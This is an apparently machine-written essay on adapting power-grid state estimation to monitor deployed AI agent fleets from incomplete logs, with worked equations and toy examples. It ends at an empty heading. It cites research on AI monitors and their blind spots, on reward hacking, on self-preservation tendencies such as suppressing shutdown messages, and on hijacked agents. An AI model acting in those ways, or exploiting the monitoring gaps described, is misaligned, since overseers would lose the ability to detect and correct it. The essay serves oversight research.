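# Can power-grid state estimation be used to monitor deployed AI systems from incomplete logs?

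## How grid operators estimate what they cannot measure, and what records AI systems leave

Utilities have used power-system state estimation since the 1970s to calculate the condition of a whole electricity network from meter readings that are incomplete, noisy and sometimes plainly wrong. They also run two tests, one to check whether the readings received are enough to determine the network's condition and another to check whether those readings agree with one another.

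People who want to monitor deployed AI systems have a similar problem. An AI fleet here means all the running copies of AI models and agents that a monitor wants to know about, whoever operates them. (An agent is a model that takes actions through software tools, rather than only answering as a chatbot does.) No single organisation has a full record of what a fleet does. Model companies, cloud companies and the services on which agents act may each hold some of the records, but they keep them for different lengths of time, and some keep none. Whether a monitor could usefully run the grid's two tests on these records is still an open question, and the answer depends on what the grid calculation needs and what the AI records contain.

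### Why a control room estimates

*Monitoring and Optimization for Power Grids* (Giannakis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2013) describes a grid as a network of buses connected by lines. A bus is a junction, such as the point where a power station connects or a substation that supplies a town, and a line is a power line or a transformer. Because the current alternates, the voltage at each bus is a wave, with a height (the voltage magnitude) and a timing relative to a reference bus (the voltage angle). On a high-voltage line, power flows from the bus whose wave is ahead to the bus whose wave is behind, nearly in proportion to the difference in angle. The magnitudes and angles at all the buses make up the network's state. Someone who knows the state and the electrical properties of the lines can calculate every flow in the network.

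Ordinary meters measure power flows, power entering or leaving at a bus, and voltage magnitudes. Electronic devices in the substations, called remote terminal units, send these readings to the control room every few seconds. The meters do not measure angles, and their readings are not timed precisely enough to compare one wave with another. Newer GPS-synchronized devices do measure angles, but in many grids they cover only part of the network, so the operator mostly has to infer the state.

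State estimation is useful because a grid can be close to failure while still supplying every customer. *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024) explains that when a line overloads, protective equipment disconnects it and its power shifts to other lines, which may then overload and disconnect too. The 2003 blackout in North America spread in a cascade. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) estimates that it affected about 50 million people. To know whether losing one line would overload another, an operator has to simulate the loss. The simulation needs a complete and self-consistent starting point, but raw readings are incomplete and don't fully agree with one another.

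Control-room computers collect readings from the grid about every two seconds, according to *Power System Control Centers* (Wu, Moslehi and Bose, 2005). A state estimator turns the readings into one consistent picture of the grid. Software then simulates the loss of generators and lines and looks for overloads. North American rules require transmission operators to complete such an assessment every 30 minutes. In practice they do it every five, according to Anderson and colleagues, which leaves time to repair a run that fails. Operators also make quick checks as they scan the screens. They compare readings with each other by using a conservation law to check that the power flowing into a bus equals the power flowing out. They also compare readings with the assumed map of the network, for example by checking that a line with zero flow really has an open breaker (the switch that disconnects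 it). The formal method expresses both checks mathematically.

### Schweppe's answer, and the four operations

In the 1960s, local staff read the meters and telephoned the numbers to a control centre, where engineers put them into the equations of the circuit. Giannakis and colleagues write that the equations never had a solution, because the timing, the instruments and the circuit model were all slightly off. After a large blackout in the north-eastern United States in 1965, the commission that investigated it urged utilities to use digital computers for rapid checks on safe limits. In the foreword to Vinnakota and Nuthalapati's *Experiences on Use of State Estimator in Power System Operations* (2024), the engineer Anjan Bose recalls that operators tried to run an "on-line power flow", an exact solution computed from live readings, but the computation did not converge.

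Bose credits Fred Schweppe of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with the solution. Schweppe looked for the state that best fits all the readings, in the least-squares sense, rather than one that satisfies every reading exactly. Suppose one line brings power into a bus and two lines carry it out, and the meters read 100 megawatts in, and 58 and 45 out. These readings can't all be exact, because the two outflows add up to 103. If the three meters are equally accurate, the least-squares answer moves each reading by one megawatt, to 101 in, and 57 and 44 out. Extra meters, which would have added possible contradictions under the old approach, make Schweppe's estimate more accurate.

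*Power System Static-State Estimation, Part I* (Schweppe and Wildes, 1970) defines the state as the voltage magnitudes and angles at all buses, and the estimator as an algorithm that converts "redundant meter readings and other available information" into an estimate of that state. Engineers still use these definitions. Adoption was slow. The first system built by a commercial vendor went into operation in 1978, at the Wisconsin Electric Power Company, and in the early 1980s operators still hesitated to run the estimator because it slowed their displays. Today, Vinnakota and Nuthalapati write, operations almost come to a standstill if it fails. Bose writes that the algorithm is less than a tenth of the software and that the practical difficulty is getting the rest of the code to work too, which matters to anyone hoping to apply the method elsewhere.

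Handschin, Schweppe and colleagues (1975), in *Bad data analysis for power system state estimation*, divided the whole task into four operations:

1. *Hypothesise structure.* Assume a map: which lines are in service, which breakers are closed, how each line behaves electrically.
2. *Estimate.* Find the state that fits the readings best, given that map.
3. *Detect.* Decide whether the remaining misfit is too large for ordinary meter noise to explain.
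4. *Identify.* Find the reading, or the piece of the map, that is at fault.

An operator can detect that a reading is wrong without being able to identify which one, as the toy bus shows. Suppose the last meter reports 75 megawatts when it should report 45. The readings now disagree by 33 megawatts, more than meter noise can explain, so the error is easy to detect. But the least-squares solution adjusts each of the three readings by 11 megawatts, which gives the operator no way to tell which meter is faulty. To identify it, the operator needs more redundancy, meaning more independent measurements beyond the minimum needed to determine the state.

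Applying state estimation to an AI fleet would also require a map of the connections, in this case which systems call which others, and measurements that overlap enough to reveal inconsistencies.

### Who holds records of deployed AI

A company might use an agent to fix bugs in its software. The agent sends a prompt, perhaps through an intermediary, to a model running on a cloud company's machines. The model's output calls for a change to the code, and a separate service that stores the code makes the change. Five organisations may each have kept a record of some part of this process. Each is a log holder. Telemetry is the measurements and event records that their systems send to whoever monitors them.

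The division below is typical, though it varies considerably between contracts. Tool hosts are the services on which agents act, such as code repositories and payment systems. Published accounts hardly cover what these services keep, so their part of the division is inferred from what they can receive.

| Log holder | What its records can show | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Prompts, outputs, volume per account, flags for suspected misuse | What became of the output; traffic it has agreed not to store; open models that others run |
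| Cloud host | Identity, billing, number of requests; content under some arrangements | Purpose of the work, and its effects outside the cloud |
| Gateway (an intermediary that passes requests on and counts them by route) | Number, time and route of requests | Requests that take another route; sometimes the true destination |
| Tool host | Actions carried out, by account and time | The prompt, the model's reasoning, often whether an AI was involved |
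| Customer | The full run of its own agents, including the result | Other customers' agents; employees' use of personal accounts |

How long records are kept matters as much as who holds them. The software vendor Axoflow summarises the default retention periods. Anthropic deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, and customers can agree with the company that it stores nothing. Anthropic can keep content that breaks its usage policy for up to two years, and the scores its misuse classifiers give that content for up to seven. OpenAI keeps inputs and outputs for up to 30 days. A monitor looking back six months would therefore find some of the suspicious traffic but little ordinary traffic to compare it with.

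Cloud hosts also differ in which records they keep, so they can't be treated as one class of meter. AWS's *Data retention* describes a mode that customers can choose on Amazon's Bedrock service, in which AWS stores no requests or responses and passes none to the model provider. But for some models, AWS requires a different mode, in which it retains data and shares them with the provider. Securosis (2026) found that this was the only mode allowed for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when they launched in June 2026. Claude models from before Fable 5 kept the old terms, so two models from the same company on the same cloud can leave records in different places. A customer's question on Microsoft Learn describes another arrangement, in which Anthropic processes the prompts and outputs on infrastructure it manages, while Microsoft handles identity, billing and the interface.

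Gateways count traffic, but many of them keep little else. Eden AI, a gateway that sits in front of models, stores no content unless the customer switches logging on. Tangle's *Zero Data Retention (ZDR)* states that some of the operators its gateway sends requests to report their own model provider, and that the gateway cannot verify these reports. This is a more serious problem than missing content, because the gateway may count every request correctly and still attribute some to the wrong provider.

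Tool hosts are the least studied of the five. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) sorts what people monitor into five layers, and its "agentic" layer includes the choice and execution of tools, which is the caller's side of the transaction. The host's side could be more valuable to an outside monitor, because the same tool call may appear in the customer's log, a gateway's count and the host's own record, giving three readings of one quantity. If the grid's method can be used in AI monitoring, it is probably where records overlap in this way. *Agent System Operations* (2026) reports that a growing number of customers run open models on their own machines. These customers can do without a model provider or cloud host, so the tool host may have the only record outside the customer's control.

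### What practitioners report as missing

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has collected practitioners' complaints about monitoring deployed AI systems. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, NIST AI 800-4, March 2026) draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025. One workshop had 33 federal experts, another had 26 experts from outside government, and the third had 157 people from across the industry and academia. These figures add up to 216, but the document elsewhere gives a total of over 250. Nobody recorded the sessions, but staff took notes, and two reviewers sorted the statements by theme.

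Three of the findings are directly relevant to estimation. The first is fragmented logging. Participants reported trouble keeping logs across distributed infrastructure, and one of the papers under review notes that communication delays make it impossible to capture the states of many agents at one instant. The passage on fragmented logging is short, and it belongs to operational monitoring, a category that drew a smaller share of comment than most others. It suggests that the problem exists but doesn't show how large it is.

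There is much more on information sharing. According to another paper in the review, "developers, hosts and providers have only partial information", and model developers often learn how customers use their models only if the customers tell them. Participants also asked who should do the monitoring. AI has no equivalent of the grid's reliability coordinators. According to Anderson and colleagues, North America has 18 of them, each of which monitors a whole region and can give orders to the operators within it.

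The remaining finding is that labels showing whether a deployed AI system's output was right are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable", in the words of a paper that Rao and colleagues quote. Grid operators have no ground truth either, because they cannot measure the grid's true state directly. They estimate it from redundant measurements, which is possible because physical law ties the measurements together. For example, what flows into a bus must flow out. Counts of requests and tool calls may obey similar bookkeeping rules, but no one has written down such rules for whether an answer was correct or an action harmful. This suggests that the method, if it carries over, will be better at estimating how much a fleet of AI systems is doing, and where, than whether it is doing it well.

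Rao and colleagues list difficulties but give no figures for how often logs go missing or how far two holders' counts of the same events diverge. An estimator would need both, and the research literature does not supply them. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 academic and practitioner sources and found none that covers an entire production system. Of the 78 that present a monitoring approach or tool, only nine evaluate it in live use, and 45 report no formal evaluation.

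### Three meanings of "observability"

Anyone who reads about both fields will meet the word "observability" constantly, and it has three different meanings.

Rudolf Kálmán introduced observability into control theory around 1960 as a property of systems that change over time. A system is observable if its outputs over some interval determine its internal state. Because the laws of motion link successive states, a series of position readings also determines an object's speed, even if no instrument measures it.

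Grid engineers usually ask whether the readings that arrived in one cycle, together with the current map of the network, determine its state uniquely. The answer can change from one minute to the next as meters drop out. It depends on where the readings come from as well as how many there are, because redundant readings in one part of the network cannot make up for missing readings in another. In tests on a standard 118-bus network, *State Estimation as In-context Tabular Prediction* (2026) reports that the usual least-squares estimator returned no answer once half the meters were gone, even though it still had 362 readings for 235 unknowns.

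In the software industry, observability means the practice of collecting logs, performance figures and traces (records that follow one request through many components), or the tools for doing so. Standard tools track processor use, memory, delays and the success rate of calls. They do not capture the meaning of a model's output, a limitation that *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) criticizes. *Agent System Operations* proposes adding checkpoints, which are periodic snapshots of an agent's memory and surroundings. With or without checkpoints, observability in the software sense is a matter of degree, whereas in the grid sense each part of the state is either observable or not, depending on whether the available readings can determine it. A fleet may produce millions of log lines a day and be highly observable in the software sense, yet be unobservable in the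 grid sense because all those lines come from two of the five log holders. The grid sense is more useful for scattered records because it concerns what a given set of readings can establish.

### Existing work that joins the two fields

No published work appears to apply the grid's observability and bad-data tests to a fleet of AI systems. A search of preprints since June 2025 instead finds researchers using AI to estimate the state of grids. *State Estimation as In-context Tabular Prediction* is typical. Its learned model returns a full state even when too few meters report for least squares to work. The closest work is *GridAnchor* (2026), from November, which concerns a set of specialised AI agents meant to protect autonomous energy systems from "cyber-physical hallucinations". It cites both a standard textbook on state estimation and a paper on why groups of language-model agents fail.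 But it concerns AI working on an energy system, where the physics of the grid still supplies the equations. For a fleet of coding or payment agents, somebody would first have to write equations that link the logs to the hidden state.

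## The equations that link logs to hidden behaviour

Both of the grid's tests start from a set of equations that give the reading each meter should show for any given state of the network. Engineers write the whole set in one line:

z = h(x) + e

Here x is the list of numbers that make up the state, and z is the list of measurements, one per meter. The function h turns a state into the readings that perfect meters would show, so it contains everything the engineer knows about which lines exist, what they connect and how power moves along them. The errors, e, are the differences between the real readings and the perfect ones. *JuliaGrid* (Cosovic, Kundacina and colleagues, 2025) treats each error as a random draw from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a variance that can differ from meter to meter. The engineer knows z, h and roughly how large the errors tend to be, and wants to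 find x.

With alternating current, h contains products of voltages and sines of angles. The estimator has to begin with a guess and correct it step by step, and Giannakis and colleagues warn that the result can depend on the guess. Engineers therefore often use a simpler version, the DC model. It neglects the resistance of the lines, sets every voltage magnitude to its nominal value and replaces the sine of a small angle with the angle itself. The power on a line is then the difference between the angles at its two ends, divided by a constant of the line (its reactance). Every reading becomes a sum of unknowns multiplied by fixed coefficients, and h shrinks to a table of those coefficients, the measurement matrix H:

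z = Hx + e

H has one row for each measurement and one column for each unknown. Weighted least squares picks the x for which the squared misfits, each divided by the variance of its meter, add up to the smallest total. The solution has a closed form:

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

The hat marks an estimate, ᵀ swaps rows and columns, and W is a table with one weight per meter, equal to 1 divided by the meter's variance. If the errors are normal and independent, x̂ is the state that makes the actual readings most probable. The diagonal of the inverse (HᵀWH)⁻¹ holds the variance of each estimated unknown, which shows how accurate the estimate is. The inverse does not exist when the readings do not determine the state, and observability analysis checks for that beforehand.

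### Three lines, two unknowns

The smallest network that shows why this works so well for grids is a ring of three buses, with a line between each pair. Let all three line constants be 1, and take bus 1 as the reference, with an angle of zero. That leaves two unknown angles, θ2 and θ3. Writing P12 for the power that flows from bus 1 to bus 2, the matrix H is:

| Flow | θ2 | θ3 |
|---|---|---|
| P12 | −1 | 0 |
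| P23 | 1 | −1 |
| P13 | 0 | −1 |

Adding the first two rows gives the third, so P12 + P23 = P13 whatever the angles are. This is because each flow is a difference of angles, and the differences from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3 add up to the difference from 1 to 3. The differences around a closed loop therefore sum to zero, which is Kirchhoff's voltage law. Kirchhoff's current law is the separate rule that what flows into a bus must flow out.

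Suppose the meters read 40 megawatts for P12, 20 for P23 and 63 for P13, and the P13 meter has a standard error of 2 megawatts while the other two have 1. The loop equation requires P12 + P23 to equal P13, but the readings differ by 3 megawatts. Weighted least squares gives θ2 = −40.5 and θ3 = −61, which imply flows of 40.5, 20.5 and 61. The P13 reading is corrected by 2 megawatts and the others by 0.5 each, because each correction is proportional to the meter's variance, and the P13 meter's variance is four times that of either other meter.

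In a real network, the reduction in unknowns is much greater. The standard 118-bus test network has 186 lines. In the DC model, 117 unknown angles determine the flows on all of them, as well as the power entering or leaving at every bus. Even with exact readings of the power at every bus, the current law alone would supply only 117 independent equations for the 186 flows. The voltage law supplies the other 69, one for each independent loop. Grid operators can therefore estimate flows on lines that have no meter, and use surplus readings to find errors in other readings.

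### A small example fleet

Two model providers, A and B, run agents that act on two tool hosts, P and Q. (P here is a host, not a power flow.) The hidden quantities are how many actions of one kind, such as file writes, take each of the four routes. The true values, in thousands per hour, are 60 from A to P, 40 from A to Q, 30 from B to P and 70 from B to Q. Each provider logs how many actions its models requested and each host logs how many it carried out, but neither breaks its total down by route. A gateway may count the routes separately. Every log has a standard error of 1,000 actions per hour.

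| Log | A to P | A to Q | B to P | B to Q | True reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Provider B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Host P | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 90 |
| Host Q | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 110 |
| Gateway, A to P | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Gateway, A to Q | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Gateway, B to P | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 30 |
| Gateway, B to Q | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 70 |

The four middle columns are the matrix H for this fleet. One advantage over the grid's matrix is that every coefficient is 0 or 1, so the equations are exactly linear and nobody has to measure a line constant. The equations hold as long as each action appears exactly once in every log that should contain it, in the same hour and under the same definition. With all eight logs, weighted least squares estimates each route's count with a standard error of about 0.68, compared with 1 for the gateway's count alone,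 because the totals add information about individual routes even though each total covers more than one.

The standard error of 1 needs justifying because a monitor would find it the hardest number to supply. If actions arrived independently at a steady average rate, the hourly count would vary by about its square root, which for 100,000 actions is about 316, or 0.3%. That variation would not be an error in the log, since a complete log holds every action from the hour. Sampling noise matters only if the monitor wants an underlying rate or if the holder logs a sample. Logging faults are usually larger. A dropped batch containing 1% of the hour's records removes 1,000 actions from the count, and a host that logs retries as new actions could easily add as many.

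The grid's error model fits these faults poorly. Lost records only lower a count, so the errors do not average out to zero, and one software bug can shift every hour's count in the same direction. Logs also lack the rated accuracy that meters have, so the monitor would have to estimate each log's error from how far it disagreed with other logs in the past.

### No voltage law for agents

The counting identities in the table play the same role as Kirchhoff's current law. Everything A sends out must arrive at P or Q, and the two providers' totals must equal the two hosts' totals. The four routes also form a loop, from A to P to B to Q and back to A, as the three lines do in the ring, but no equation holds around this loop. Physical properties determine how power divides between parallel lines, whereas customers, developers and the agents themselves decide whether an action goes to P or to Q.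 Each route is therefore a separate unknown, and a fleet of 20 providers and 50 hosts could have 1,000 of them.

Steinder and Franke (2026), in *Towards an Agent Operating System*, give a reason to expect no such law. They write that conventional services call each other along paths that engineers have laid out and tested, whereas agents "design their own interaction patterns as they go", and the same input can lead to different behaviour. But they are arguing for a new kind of operating system, and they don't measure how variable agent traffic is. Even if individual agents are unpredictable, their total traffic could be predictable, as it is with cars on a road, so a statistical regularity might be able to replace the missing law.

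The simplest candidate rule is that every provider's actions divide between the hosts in the same proportions. Host P receives 90 thousand of the 200 thousand actions, so the rule predicts that 45 thousand of A's 100 thousand go to P. The true figure is 60 thousand. An error of 15 thousand is far too large when the logs are accurate to 1 thousand. The rule fails because A's customers use P more than B's customers do.

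A's own past is a better candidate. If 60% of its actions went to P last month, the monitor can add the equation "A to P equals 0.6 times A's total". If the share drifts by five percentage points, the equation will be wrong by 5,000 actions, and weighted least squares should give it one twenty-fifth the weight of a log. The equation still helps where no log exists. The five-point drift is a guess, because nobody appears to have published how steady such shares are.

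The best evidence on regularity is about how often models misbehave, not where their traffic goes. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message and had a newer model write the next reply. An AI grader counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, then again in real traffic after the newer model's release. Across 60 pairs of a misbehaviour and a release, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

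A correlation on a logarithmic scale can be high even when individual predictions are several times too large or too small, provided the rates span a much wider range. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst for GPT-5.4 was for a form of cheating called calculator hacking, with a predicted rate of 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and an actual rate of 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how faithfully they could reproduce the tools. They estimate that a perfect simulation would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5. Assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model did almost as well, giving the better forecast in 9 of the 20 categories. Rates also often varied more within one model's deployment than from one model to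 the next.

A monitor could enter these regularities as pseudo-measurements, which are forecasts that stand in for readings, weighted to reflect that they may be wrong by a factor of several. The voltage law ties the grid's flows together tightly enough to expose a faulty meter, which these regularities cannot do. They would also be least reliable when a monitor needs them most. Ohm's law holds during a blackout, but last month's traffic shares may not hold after a new model release, a change of default tool or an attack.

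### What to choose as the state

This would matter little if another choice of x worked as well for AI fleets as voltages do for grids. Voltages make a good state because there are few of them, they determine everything else of interest, and engineers know the coefficients that link them to the meter readings. Counts of actions by route also have known coefficients, but there are many counts, and they describe only how much activity there is and where.

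Rates of a behaviour are closer to what a monitor needs to measure. *Wink* (2026), which describes a system for getting coding agents back on track, uses AI classifiers on 42,920 real coding sessions and finds misbehaviour, such as ignoring instructions or failed tool calls, in about 29% of them. However, rates are awkward as state variables. The number of bad actions is the rate times the total number of actions, so the equation is nonlinear if both are unknown. Rates also don't add up across log holders. It is simpler to estimate the numbers of bad actions and total actions, which do add up, and then divide.

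Grouping copies by model version can reduce the number of unknowns. If every copy of a version misbehaves at the same known rate, the monitor only has to work out how much traffic each version handles. Suppose two versions have misbehaviour rates of 1% and 3%. If they handle 100,000 actions between them and 1,600 are bad, the second version must have handled 30,000. The rates are coefficients in H, like line constants in the grid, and an error in them can make the traffic estimate badly wrong. If the second version's real rate is 2%, the same traffic produces 1,300 bad actions, and the monitor concludes that the version handled only 15,000. *Wink* also shows how quickly such coefficients go out of date. Claude Opus 4.5 strayed from its instructions less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, but it got stuck in loops and had failed tool calls more often.

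The most ambitious choice of what to estimate would be the models' inner dispositions. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) propose to treat language models as having hidden properties, such as a tendency towards self-preservation, and to infer these from behaviour. They built 11 test environments in which a model could do something people would disapprove of, such as suppressing a message that recommends shutting it down. They randomly varied 12 features of each environment, such as whether the model was under threat, and collected more than 600,000 samples from 23 models. They fitted an equation in which the log-odds of bad behaviour (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the probability of its absence) equal a baseline plus a contribution from each feature.

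This is effectively a measurement equation, and it shows the problems a disposition-based estimator would face. When Järviniemi and colleagues pool models and environments, they hold the features' contributions constant but fit a separate baseline for every pair of a model and an environment, which means up to 253 baselines for 23 models and 11 environments. The number of unknowns grows with the number of pairs, as it does for routes. They also controlled the features, which a monitor can't do with production traffic. They think inference from less structured data is possible but harder. Different dispositions can also produce the same record. A model that interferes less with its own shutdown may care less about surviving, or it may have become less inclined to interfere with any process that people have set up.

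*Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (Arigbabu, 2026) suggests describing an agent by how varied its behaviour is, measured as entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of each action, tool or sequence of steps in the log. Entropy is zero for an agent that always does the same thing, and calculating it requires no access to the model's internals. It may well help an engineer notice that one agent has changed. But it has a basic defect as a state, because separate entropies cannot be added or averaged to get the joint entropy. In the example fleet, A's 60–40 split between the hosts has an entropy of 0.97 bits, B's 30–70 split has 0.88, and their joint traffic, split 90–110, has 0.99. One holder's entropy therefore cannot serve as a check on another's. A monitor that has estimated the counts can calculate the entropy from them, but it cannot recover the counts from the entropy.

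Although counts don't reduce the number of unknowns, they are the best state available because they are the only candidate whose equations need no calibration. They lose this advantage when a machine can't recognise with certainty what is being counted.

### Counting behaviour through a classifier

A host can count file writes mechanically. To count harmful or deceptive actions it needs a classifier, which today is often another language model that reads the transcript and gives a verdict. The classifier's sensitivity is the share of harmful actions that it flags. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags by mistake, and its specificity is 1 minus that rate. If b of n actions are harmful, the expected number of flags is:

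flags = sensitivity × b + false-positive rate × (n − b)

This is one more row of the measurement model, and it is linear in b and n. Dividing by n and solving gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out for AI judges:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

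The correction works well for common behaviours and badly for rare ones. Suppose that 0.1% of 100,000 actions are harmful, that the classifier has a sensitivity of 95%, and that the monitor assumes a false-positive rate of 1%. The estimate then depends almost entirely on whether the assumed 1% is right:

| Real false-positive rate | Flags | Estimated rate of harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 994 | 0 (the formula gives a negative number) |
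| 1.0% | 1,094 | 0.10% |
| 1.1% | 1,194 | 0.21% |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the false-positive rate can double the estimate or reduce it to zero. Errors in sensitivity matter far less. If the classifier caught 85% of harmful actions instead of the assumed 95%, the estimate would fall only from 0.10% to 0.09%. The vast majority of flags come from harmless actions, because there are 999 of those for every harmful one.

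Estimating a false-positive rate of about 1% with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes roughly 10,000 harmless transcripts with reliable labels. Calibration sets are often much smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the correction to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers make similar points. It estimates its AI judge's specificity at 96.8% from 94 pairs of comments, three of which the judge got wrong, so the false-positive rate has a standard error of almost two percentage points. The paper sets the estimate to zero whenever the flagged rate falls below the false-positive rate. This is sensible, but when a behaviour is rare, a zero produced this way is not evidence that the behaviour is absent.

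The weights in weighted least squares account for errors in the readings, z, but not for errors in H, the matrix that links those readings to hidden behaviour. A wrong false-positive rate is an error in H. In the table above, chance variation in the number of flags is about 33, while the miscalibration adds 100. An estimator that accounted only for chance variation would give a wrong estimate with too small a margin of error.

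### How accurate AI judges are

Recent measurements give little reason to think that monitors can know these coefficients to a tenth of a percentage point. The most favourable figures measure how often AI judges agree with people. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones for their users, reports that an AI judge and human annotators agreed on 95.7% of individual criteria over 100 transcripts. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used a larger set of 931 transcripts, in which people had labelled the agent's attempt a success or a failure. Judges matched these labels in 76% to 91% of cases, depending on the method and the underlying model. The labels are also uncertain, since pairs of annotators agreed only 88% of the time before they discussed their differences. Wang and colleagues also found that one underlying model tended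 to reject successes while another tended to accept failures, so switching judges may change the direction of a monitor's error as well as its size.

About half of those 931 attempts succeeded. Accuracy on such a balanced set is a poor guide to how well a judge would pick out rare behaviour. A judge that is right 91% of the time on harmful and harmless actions alike would flag 91 of the 100 harmful actions in the earlier example, along with almost 9,000 harmless ones.

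Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports much lower false-positive rates for a classifier that reads what a coding agent is about to do and blocks dangerous actions. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. A sample of that size leaves a standard error of about 0.06 percentage points, which is still more than half of a true rate of 0.1%. The miss rate depended on the test. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, but only 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, after further work, the system blocked 89% of the dangerous commands planted in a study with 1,053 paid testers, who themselves caught 13.6%. It missed 7% of a separate set of synthetic attacks, and Anthropic warns against reading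 that figure as the miss rate on real traffic. The classifier is clearly useful as a safeguard, but it has no single sensitivity that a monitor could put into H.

The false-positive rate also varies. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines detectors for spotting when an attacker has taken control of an agent. One of them flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs but 38.7% of harmless runs that looked suspicious. If suspicious-looking harmless runs grew by one percentage point of traffic and ordinary ones shrank by the same amount, the overall false-positive rate would rise by 0.27 points, more than the error that doubled the estimate above. With attacks at 0.1% of runs, only about 4 in 1,000 of this detector's alerts would be real, even though it does well on the usual measure, giving a random attack a higher score than a random harmless run 88%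 of the time. Two other detectors in the same study made almost no mistakes on data similar to their training data, so precision need not be poor when the traffic stays familiar.

A judge can also fail for reasons unrelated to its ability to read a transcript. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compares the built-in quality check of an agent that takes food and drink orders with a full human review. In one batch, the check caught two of nine recurring problems. In another batch of 100 conversations, it flagged nothing, while reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The underlying AI judge had detected many problems. In a later set of 220 conversations, it noted a suspected bug in 125, but it had no category for most of them and filed them under "brand voice". The software that decided whether a conversation passed also never read the judge's scores. The samples are small and come from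 one company's system, but they show where the correction stops working. A check that never flags anything has a sensitivity and a false-positive rate of zero, so the formula divides zero by zero.

Comparisons between models are more reliable than estimates of how often misbehaviour occurs. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), three AI judges read the same 2,583 emails between trading agents and classed 12.6%, 11.5% and 10.4% as misaligned. They ranked the agents' 13 underlying models in nearly the same order, though this agreement would mean less if the judges made the same mistakes. A spread of two percentage points is tolerable when the rate is about 12%, but it would be too large for measuring a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand actions.

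Even a comparison between providers requires the judge to have the same error rates on both. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that a monitor can reuse one calibration for several models only on that assumption. The alternative it discusses starts from the rate that people find in a labelled sample of a model's own outputs, and adds the difference between the judge's flagged rate in the full traffic and in that sample. This needs fresh human labels for every model. Without them, a monitor could be badly wrong about the example fleet. Suppose A and B have the same true rate of harmful actions, 0.1%, but the judge's false-positive rate is 0.9% on A's transcripts and 1.1% on B's, perhaps because B's models write in a style that the judge is more likely to flag. A monitor that assumed a false-positive rate of 1% for both would report no harmful actions at A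 and about 200 an hour at B.

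## Observability analysis: do the logs determine the state?

A control room's software runs observability analysis before it estimates anything. This check uses the measurement matrix H but not the readings, so a monitor could run it on an AI fleet before receiving any logs, as long as it knew what each log counts.

The readings determine the state if H has full column rank, meaning it has as many independent rows as there are unknowns. (Rows are independent if none of them is a combination of the others.) If H has fewer, at least one change to the state leaves every reading unchanged. All such changes make up the null space of H. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient-Based Multi-Area Distribution System State Estimation*, accordingly define an unobservable state as a set of values n, not all zero, for which Hn = 0. More accurate meters do not help, because even perfect readings would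 be the same before and after such a change.

The example fleet fails this test if the monitor has only the four totals that providers A and B and hosts P and Q report. The providers' totals add up to the same number as the hosts' totals, so any three of the totals determine the fourth. The rank is therefore 3, but there are four unknown route counts. For example, suppose one of A's actions moves from host Q to host P, and one of B's moves from P to Q. In the order A to P, A to Q, B to P, B to Q, the route counts change by (+1, −1, −1, +1), but all four totals stay the same. Repeating the swap doesn't change them either.

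Software can detect the problem while it factorises the gain matrix, HᵀWH, which weighted least squares has to invert. It eliminates the unknowns one at a time, dividing at each step by a number called a pivot. If the readings leave part of the state undetermined, at least one pivot is zero. For the four totals, with equal weights of 1, the pivots are 2, 1.5, 1.33 and 0. *Observability analysis and bad data processing for state estimation with equality constraints* extends this check to facts that the operator knows exactly, such as the zero net power at a bus with no generator or customer. In a fleet, the equivalent is a route that cannot carry traffic, for instance because a provider's agents have no accounts on a host.

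Skipping the test is risky because software can produce an answer even when the logs don't determine the state. A common way around a zero pivot is to choose, among all the states that fit, the one with the smallest sum of squares. For the example fleet, this gives 45, 55, 45 and 55 thousand actions on the four routes. These estimates match all four totals exactly, but each is wrong by 15,000 actions.

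### The spanning-tree test

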